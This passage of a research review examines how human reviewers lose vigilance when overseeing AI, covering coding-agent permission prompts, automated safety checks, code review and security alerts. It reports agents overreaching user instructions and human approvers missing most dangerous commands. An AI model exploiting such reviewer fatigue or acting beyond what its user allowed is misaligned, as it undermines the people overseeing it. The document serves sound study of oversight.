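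Studies of time of day have had mixed results. Backmann and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that Norwegian radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers and raised fewer false alarms as the day went on. *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates* (2017), which covers 222,577 women in the English Midlands, reports the lowest recall rates between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. and the lowest detection rates between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m.

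*Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (Radiological Society of North America, 2022) describes a US study in which radiologists with five years of experience or less became more likely to recall women as the day went on. Their odds of recall on tomosynthesis rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day, while more experienced radiologists showed no such increase. This suggests that experience protects against some effects of a long day. However, false alarms rose in this study, whereas they fell within English and Norwegian sessions. The hour of the day is also a poor measure of how long someone has been reading without a break.

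### AI-supported reading

AI can change the reader's task. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared ordinary double reading with a system in which AI helped radiologists detect cancers and assigned each case to one or two of them (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. With AI, radiologists had fewer readings to do and could use its assessment, but the trial did not measure time on task, so it does not show whether AI affects the vigilance decrement.

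## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A wrong command can delete work or publish private data, so many agents first show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve an action before it runs. Like a baggage screener, the developer who answers these prompts judges a series of items that are almost all harmless, and each one stays on the screen until they decide. The critical signal is a dangerous command. Refusing it is a hit, approving it is a miss, and refusing a harmless command is a false alarm.

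However, the screener has only the images to look at, while the developer is trying to finish a piece of software, and every prompt interrupts that work.

### What a permission prompt shows

The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes an example of an approval prompt. It contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can answer yes or no, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about similar commands, including in later sessions on the same project. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the developer, reviews actions. Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking, such as those that list the contents of a folder.

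The prompt shows the command but not necessarily what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains, and the developer would have to open that file to know what that is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information.

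### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed this to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve prompts with less scrutiny as they accumulate.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who never read anything would approve 100%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, whereas most single commands are steps in work they have already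 requested.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered survey questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. (They could choose more than one answer.) One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not, even after the study adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

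A third of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time. Users also let more sessions run without approval prompts as they gain experience, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the share at about 20% for new users. Both changes happen over months, and neither shows whether people become less careful within a session.

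Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still allow.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers did a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

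The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table shows how the two overlapped. Anthropic gives the totals and the numbers of commands that only the testers or only the check caught, and the other two numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
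| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were worse at catching the commands that the check missed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but notes that the check still misses 11% of these commands. It may miss more in practice, since in Anthropic's earlier evaluation it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the same evaluation, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

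Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked a roughly constant share of dangerous commands, which suggests that the later ones were no harder to recognize, at least for software.

### How many misses the decline explains

Late refusals were less than a third as common as early ones, but this decline accounts for few of the misses, because testers missed most of the commands from the start. Had they refused 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Those 36 are 4% of the 910 they missed.

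With longer sessions, the decline would still explain only a small share of the misses. If every dangerous command had come after 50 prompts, testers refusing 5% of them would have caught about 53 and missed 1,000. Fresh testers would have caught 126 of those 1,000, or about an eighth.

The testers' loss of 12 percentage points is close to the drop of about 10 on Norman Mackworth's clock test after half an hour, but the testers started from a much lower level than airport screeners. Screeners detected roughly 87% to 94% of planted threats early in a stint, while the testers approved five out of six dangerous commands when they had hardly begun. A break could at best return the testers to that starting level.

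### Whether testers really became less careful

Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. This matters because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one. Suppose that careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands no matter how many prompts they have seen, and hasty testers refuse none. If careful testers make up 85% of the early group and 25% of the late group, the refusal rate falls from 17% to 5% even though nobody has become less careful.

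Molloy and Parasuraman avoided this problem in their flight simulator by deciding in advance whether the single failure would come early or late. A study of permission prompts could similarly assign each tester a prompt number, such as 10 or 60, and keep them working until they reached it.

Even if the dangerous command appears at a random position, a tester who has answered 60 prompts has also been working longer than one who has answered ten. Approval fatigue predicts that the number of prompts matters, whereas many explanations of the vigilance decrement also predict a decline with time alone. To separate the effects of prompts and time, an experimenter could have two groups work for an hour, one with 20 prompts and the other with 100, and place the dangerous command at the same minute in both.

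If testers did change, the published figures do not show how, because they include no false alarms. Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session, the rejection rate in ordinary use. With a hit rate of 17%, that gives a d′ of about 0.93. The hit rate could then have dropped to 5% for at least three reasons:

| What changed | Late refusals of harmless commands |
|---|---|
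| Testers demanded more evidence, with the same d′ | 0.5% |
| Testers stopped reading 70% of prompts and approved them all | 0.9% |
| Testers became less able to recognize danger and refused harmless commands as often as before | 3% |

In the third case d′ would fall to about 0.24, so testers could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The other two cases would be hard to distinguish without very many harmless prompts, but the study had many times more of them than dangerous ones.

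The testers also had none of their own work at risk, whereas a developer who might lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt that mentions deletion. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in real use than one per session, which should make people expect them less, so it is unclear whether developers at work would do better or worse than 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be valuable.

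### Why fresh testers missed so much

People probably don't miss dangerous commands mainly because they can't recognize them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands across 40,000 plays* describes a browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players made 409,000 decisions, and about 34% of the commands were threats. They caught about two-thirds of the threats overall and 88% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to erase everything on the computer.

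The players knew they were looking for threats, met them often and had nothing else to do, whereas the testers had a coding task and no warning. People in Parasuraman's flight simulator also missed far more automation failures when they had other tasks besides watching the gauges. The testers' low starting level may therefore be closer to automation complacency than to a vigilance decrement. However, the commands and the people also differed, and the players' hits came with many false alarms. For instance, they blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

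Players missed less often over the first few commands, then more often toward the end of a game. This looks like practice followed by a decrement, but the game's author points out that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. Haste is hard to separate from fatigue in a timed game.

Reviewers can also miss violations because they have too little information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier.

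The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a brief description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Another 20 saw the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of its consequences, linked to the earlier steps. They approved 24%, partly because they were more willing to refuse any request. They refused 14% of safe requests, compared with 8% in the first group. But the extra information also helped them tell unsafe requests from safe ones, since d′, calculated from these pooled rates, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. A plain log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between that and 24% could be due to chance.

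The better decisions took longer, with the median time per request doubling from 16 to 33 seconds. At those rates, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, and developers who already find the prompts tiresome might switch them off. Hossain and colleagues also warn that people may stop paying attention when violations are rare. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, so the benefit might not last through a long day of harmless requests.

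### A model of a reviewer's capacity

If each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea with a simulation. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, which Turan calls escalation. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

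r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has examined so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches everything. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each action until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Lowering the threshold for human review lets fewer dangerous actions run automatically, but it gives the reviewer more actions to examine, and the reviewer approves more dangerous ones by mistake. Turan simulated this trade-off at every threshold, using 125 actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking.

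| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25 actions, escalating everything lets through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best setting. That setting still sends the reviewer 80 actions, more than three times their capacity. The software judges these difficult actions so poorly that even an overloaded reviewer is worth consulting.

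The simulation assumes fatigue rather than measures it. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and that a study of real reviewers would have to establish the shape of that decline. The exact percentages also depend on the selection of actions, which one person labeled, and probably on their order. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, about 52% of them would get through at full escalation with a capacity of 25, according to the formula, instead of 57%.

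The formula also depends only on the number of prompts. It implies that a reviewer who handles 125 actions in an hour becomes as unreliable as one who handles them over a week, and that rest makes no difference. But Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour of rest. A more realistic version would let ℓ shrink during breaks.

Anthropic's testers, like the reviewer Turan assumes, caught a smaller share of dangerous actions as they reviewed more prompts, but they started at 17% rather than 100%. Suppose, using the testers' numbers, that a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the next 50. If danger is equally likely throughout, the reviewer catches 11% over the 100 prompts. If software halved the number of prompts without letting any dangerous action run, the reviewer would catch 17%.

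The software could let about a third of the dangerous actions run unseen without making the result worse, since 17% of the remaining two-thirds is about 11%. This is because the prompts gave so little protection in the first place, so it isn't a reason to use such software. Letting a third of the dangerous actions run unseen would matter far more with a reviewer who catches most of them when fresh, as Turan assumes.

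### Whether fewer prompts help

Reducing the number of prompts could help in two ways. People would have fewer chances to tire of them, and if software removed mainly harmless prompts, a larger share of the rest would be dangerous. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and software removes 95% of the harmless ones, about 2% of the remaining prompts are dangerous. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), which suggests that they would miss a smaller share of the dangerous prompts after this filtering.

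*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared people who saw different numbers of approval prompts. The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse all 18. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left the participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached.

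The people with 18 prompts refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and those with 10 refused 53.9%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but having fewer prompts did not appear to help, even though overreaching actions made up 70% of the prompts in the 10-prompt group and 39% in the 18-prompt group. The 10-prompt group also spent more time on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8.

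This is a weak test of approval fatigue because the session took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants also had no real money or data at stake. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travelers might welcome.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left them with about 11 prompts on average. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and overall they stopped only about 40% of the overreach. Yan cannot say why they approved more, but fewer prompts were evidently not enough to make them stricter.

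Auto mode goes further by removing most prompts. When the automated check blocks an action, Claude normally looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic compared the two modes in real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

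These sessions involved real projects, unlike the testers', but users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no serious harm.

Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study provides little evidence of how well developers would do this, because its testers had nothing to lose and no reason to expect a dangerous command.

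## Reviewing AI-written code, AI text and automated alerts

People also check what AI systems have already produced. Developers review code that agents wrote, labelers and readers judge text, and security analysts sort through alerts from automated detectors. Much of this work does not require continuous attention, because a reviewer who loses concentration can reread the material. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh distinguish between monitoring an agent while it works and auditing its work afterward. The team they observed in a computational biology laboratory let its agents run without watching them continuously, then examined the outputs, logs and failures.

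How closely a review resembles passive watching depends on who sets the pace, how rare errors are, whether the reviewer must respond to each item, and whether they can see an error at a glance. The table compares Mackworth's clock with four tasks that researchers have studied.

| Task | Who sets the pace | How often there is something to catch | Answer required for every item | Visible at a glance |
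|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | The machine | About 1 jump in 150 | No | Yes, for a second |
| Reviewing agents' code on real projects | The reviewer | Unknown | A review, but not a verdict | Often not |
| Checking an agent's code in an experiment | The programmer | 4 tasks in 6 | Yes | Only when automatic checks fail |
| Choosing the "human" text from a pair | Mostly the reader | Every pair | Yes | No |
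| Watching simulated security alerts | The machine | 1 update in 20, or 1 in 5 | No | Only by comparing entries |

Of the four tasks, the security task is the most likely to produce a vigilance decrement because it most closely resembles the Mackworth clock test. Code review has the most data from real work, although it resembles the test least.

### Seven months of code review

Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined reviews of pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, from January to July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten and arranged their 11,429 reviews by how many the reviewer had already done.

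| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the early reviews contained only comments. Among those that reached a verdict, the share of approvals rose from about 71% to 88%.

The table compares the two extremes, but Yu and colleagues also split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

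In the same projects, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

### Careless reviewers or better code

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got used to approving agents' work and inspected it less. But the code may have improved, which would have justified less inspection. Developers updated the study's four main agents during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

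Approval rates alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose that 68% of pull requests are sound at first, and that a reviewer approves 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the defective ones, or 71% overall. The table shows two ways that figure could rise to 88%.

| | Pull requests that are sound | Defective ones that the reviewer approves | All pull requests approved | Approved ones that are defective |
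|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 68% | 20% | 71% | 9% |
| The code improves | 91% | 20% | 88% | 2% |
| The reviewer relaxes | 68% | 73% | 88% | 27% |

The figures for human code do not show why approval rose only for agents' code, because better agents could produce the same pattern. Developers may also have given agents the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, which would make the human code harder to approve.

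Yu and colleagues put more weight on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (the two changes correlated at −0.56). The researchers argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely. However, reviewers often comment because they have found a fault, so fewer comments may reflect better code rather than less effort.

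Other checks weakly suggest that the reviewers changed rather than the agents. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, whereas an updated agent would improve for everyone at once. But each person's review count rises over time, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, which is little data for separating the effect of experience from that of the date. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, about nine percentage points. This would be unlikely if only one agent had improved, but all three may have. Pull requests did not get shorter, but code can improve without getting shorter.

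Response times are also inconclusive. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests waited longer in a growing backlog, so the figure does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

Even if the reviewers did become careless, they did so over months, which is not a vigilance decrement. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, and the person could have been rested for all of them. The dataset includes the time of each review, so researchers could test whether approval also rises within a single sitting. They would also need to know how many defects got through to tell whether more approvals meant more missed defects.

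### Errors that pass the automatic checks

An experiment with known defects can measure misses directly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people write six small Python programs with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks, made an error that failed the automatic checks in two, and made an error that passed them (a silent defect) in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

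In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again might not expose it.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the last three. A vigilance decrement would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the researchers showed participants their results after the third task, and some said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly, which could have hidden a decrement. Practice may have helped too. With only one silent defect per person in each half, the experiment was not a good test for a decrement. Participants' smartwatches recorded a gradual fall in bodily arousal during the session, even as detection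 improved.

Most of the misses happened even though participants had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of these they did not recognize what it meant. A lapse of attention could explain those five, but a well-rested programmer can also choose the wrong test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar shortcut among experienced developers, who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

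A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came in the task immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence. If it holds up, people may relax after a single success, which is much faster than the drift in code review.

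### What people say about their own checking

The same participants were poor judges of whether they had caught everything. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people use such scales differently.

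Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they accepted its output without careful evaluation. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time and when the AI had done well several times. This is sometimes sensible, since not everything needs to be verified. Some users knew they were checking less, but one said that when very busy they might not even notice, and interviews cannot record lapses that people did not notice.

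Accountability can make people review more closely. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an engineer describes checking AI output line by line because they are accountable for it, and finding the work harder as a result. Boston Consulting Group has surveyed 1,488 workers about mental strain, but neither the survey nor the engineer's account measures how many errors reviewers catch. A strained reviewer may catch more than a relaxed one. People may also misjudge how hard they are working. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased the workload of programmers trying to understand code, although the work felt easier.

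Surveys and interviews can suggest why people check less, but they cannot measure how many errors people miss. They also cannot show a vigilance decrement unless researchers compare the answers with performance measured early and late in a session.

### Judging and labeling text

One study of text did make that comparison and found no change. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned about half of them that an AI detection tool would scan the result. Another 251 people then read pairs of these pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human".

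Across 1,999 pairs, readers chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Tabach divided each reader's choices into thirds and found rates of 54.1% in the first, 54.3% in the second and 54.0% in the last. Tabach concludes there was no clear effect of fatigue.

This is a very weak test. The average reader judged only eight pairs, fewer than three in each third. Every pair contained a piece to pick, so readers never went long without a target. Because they had to choose one of the two, greater caution would not have changed their score, and a guess during a lapse would have been right half the time.

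The score also had almost no room to fall, because a reader who guessed would choose the warned writer's piece 50% of the time, only four points below the actual average. Each third contained about 666 choices, so the difference between one third and another has a margin of error of about five points. The study could therefore easily have missed a complete loss of whatever ability the readers had at the start.

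The choices are also doubtful as a measure of AI detection. Most writers in both groups had pasted in much of the chatbot's text, so many pairs had no correct answer. Readers could also stop whenever they liked, and they finished only 76 of the 315 sessions they started. Those who got tired may have left before their choices changed.

Data labelers, who sort examples for training AI systems, make longer runs of similar judgments. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelers sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. The researchers left out later tweets partly because the data showed possible signs of fatigue, so they did not measure the effect of fatigue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compares five ways of presenting tweets to people who labeled hate speech and offensive language. The researchers suspected that order and fatigue affected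 the labels but had not tested this.

Faster labeling could come from practice, haste or both. To measure a decrement, an experimenter would have to mix in tweets with agreed labels and compare errors on equally difficult ones early and late in a session. Comparable measurements are hard to find for content moderators or people who check facts in AI output.

### Watching security alerts

Software flags suspicious activity on computer networks, and security analysts decide which alerts are real attacks. Most alerts are false, even when the software is good, because attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack, and the software flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, it flags 99 attacks and 999 harmless events, so only 9% of its alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026)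 names this as a main cause of alert fatigue.

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base, none of them working analysts, on a simplified version of this job. The screen showed two lists of six network addresses, each with a two-digit number for the type of connection. At regular intervals, a new entry appeared at the top of each list and the oldest dropped off the bottom. Participants had to press the space bar within three seconds if a new entry exactly matched another in the same list. They did this for 40 minutes without a break.

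The researchers varied the event rate and the prevalence of matches, with six people in each group. The table shows the percentage of matches detected.

| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
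| Average of the four groups | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

On average, detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped by about 11 percentage points, whereas most of the loss usually comes early. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that participants worked hard at first because they were well paid and believed the task mattered to the Air Force, and that detection fell when their mental resources ran low. The opportunity-cost theory could explain the same drop as a loss of willingness to continue.

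The average also makes the late drop look more reliable than it is. In the group with the fewest matches, each person had only four to detect in ten minutes. The spread of the scores implies that one or two of the six people accounted for at least four of the group's six misses in the last period. The group with the most matches showed no decline, although the groups were too small to establish that they differed. False alarms were below 1% and the researchers did not analyze them, so the experiment cannot show whether participants became more cautious, less able or less attentive.

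The update rate affected performance more than time on task did. Participants detected 89% of matches at the slower rate and 66% at the faster one, and in pilot tests people could not do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute. Sawyer and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by flooding a network with harmless events that the software flags, so that analysts have more alerts to judge and a smaller share are real. *Hacking The Human* tested the effect of rarity by giving people 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, and also found the prevalence effect.

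People with security experience have also shown a decline. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes an experiment by McIntire and colleagues with 20 military and civilian cyber defenders. The defenders watched for three suspicious addresses they had memorized, and for network traffic that crossed a red line on a graph. Their performance began to decline in under 20 minutes. Guidetti and colleagues object that the task used few of an analyst's skills and lasted only 40 minutes at a time, while military cyber defenders may work more than ten hours a day with very few breaks.

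The same three researchers then built a more realistic task, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023). They tested 25 security staff and trainees, who worked across three screens for an hour. One screen showed icons that flickered when an intruder touched a decoy file. On the second, participants rated the severity of alerts from memory. On the third, they reported any address whose alerts had passed a limit. Everyone did the task twice, once at a constant difficulty and once with the difficulty rising from the lowest setting to the highest.

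When difficulty was constant, 24 of the 25 people improved over the hour, even though every setting was at its hardest from the start. The average score rose by roughly 13 percentage points. When difficulty increased, the average score fell by roughly 27 points, and 24 of the 25 people did worse.

Guidetti and colleagues regard the contrast as evidence that the task is a valid test of vigilance. But the decline is weak evidence about the effect of time on task, because the signals also became harder to detect. By the end, the icons flickered 48 times a second, close to the limit of what people can see, and appeared twice as often as at the beginning. A fresh analyst would probably have done worse at those settings too. The constant version is a better test of time on task, and performance improved during it. Practice could have hidden a decrement, since even experienced staff were new to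 these screens, but having three varied jobs may also have kept them engaged. In the experiment by Gyles and colleagues, the performance of the 180 people who watched network readings hardly declined either, though they had only one simple job.

None of these experiments measured analysts on a normal shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* proposes measuring the difference between an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift and later in it. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, as it is at the X-ray checkpoint. If 9% of alerts were real, an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 91% of the time. Recording hits and false alarms instead would require the employer to know which alerts were real, and a successful attack may leave no trace.

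## Countermeasures and their measured effects

A remedy for the vigilance decrement can at best keep people detecting as well as they did at the start of a watch. When people start out badly, as Anthropic's testers did, measures that improve detection from the first minute, such as better information, may prevent more misses. The decline matters more when people start out well, as airport screeners do, and a break is the simplest way to counter it.

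### Brief task switches

Norman Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour of rest, but few employers can afford to have watchers rest half the time. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras proposed that a brief change of task might be enough. They reasoned that people lose track of a goal much as they stop noticing a constant sensation, which they called goal habituation, and that setting the goal aside for a moment would restore it.

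*Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011) tested whether short breaks from a task prevent the decline in performance. The 84 participants watched lines on a screen and pressed a key when a shorter line replaced the usual one. The task lasted 50 minutes according to the University of Illinois and 40 according to Live Science's *Distract Yourself*. Two of the four groups memorized four digits beforehand. Performance declined steeply in the group that recalled the digits only at the end, but did not decline in the group that also had to recall them now and then during the task.

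Both groups had to remember the digits, so the memory load does not explain the difference. The result is also hard to explain with the depletion theory, because recalling digits is extra work rather than rest. However, each group had only about 21 people.

In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) tested whether brief task switches or cues could prevent the vigilance decrement in 498 people. During a visual monitoring task, some participants switched tasks briefly, some received cues unrelated to the task, and others had neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts in every group. The groups also reported similar workloads and numbers of unrelated thoughts. In a later experiment they ran with Ross, a one-minute rest reversed the decline if it came early in the task, but a brief task switch did not.

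The larger sample makes this the stronger evidence, and employers should not count on brief switches to prevent a decline. But Helton and Russell defend the depletion theory and worked on both experiments that contradict Ariga and Lleras, so a replication by an independent group would help.

### Rest compared with a change of task

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) used a longer interruption to compare rest with other activities. They had 521 students watch small ovals flash on a screen 50 times a minute and press a key when an oval appeared 25 millimeters from the center instead of 20. After 3.5 minutes, each student spent 1.75 minutes resting, doing another task or continuing to watch the ovals. All of them then watched the ovals again for the same length of time.

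The table compares their performance just before and just after the interruption. The measure of sensitivity is A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting, with a countdown on the screen | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 (not significant) | 4 ms slower (not significant) |
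| Watching for a particular letter | +0.004 (not significant) | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 (not significant) | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing the watch | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

A′ is not a pure measure of ability, but the rested students also responded faster, so the rest probably helped. In a similar experiment with 266 students, responses slowed by 18 milliseconds after a rest and by 70 without one.

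Helton and Russell argue that an interruption helps more the less it draws on the same mental resources as the watch. They predicted that rest would be best, remembering letters second and continuing the watch worst, with the other two tasks in between. The results fit this prediction on both measures. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders would have fit, but that figure overstates the strength of the evidence because most theories would put rest first and continuing last. That leaves six possible orders for the middle three tasks, two of which fit the prediction, so chance alone would produce a match one time in three.

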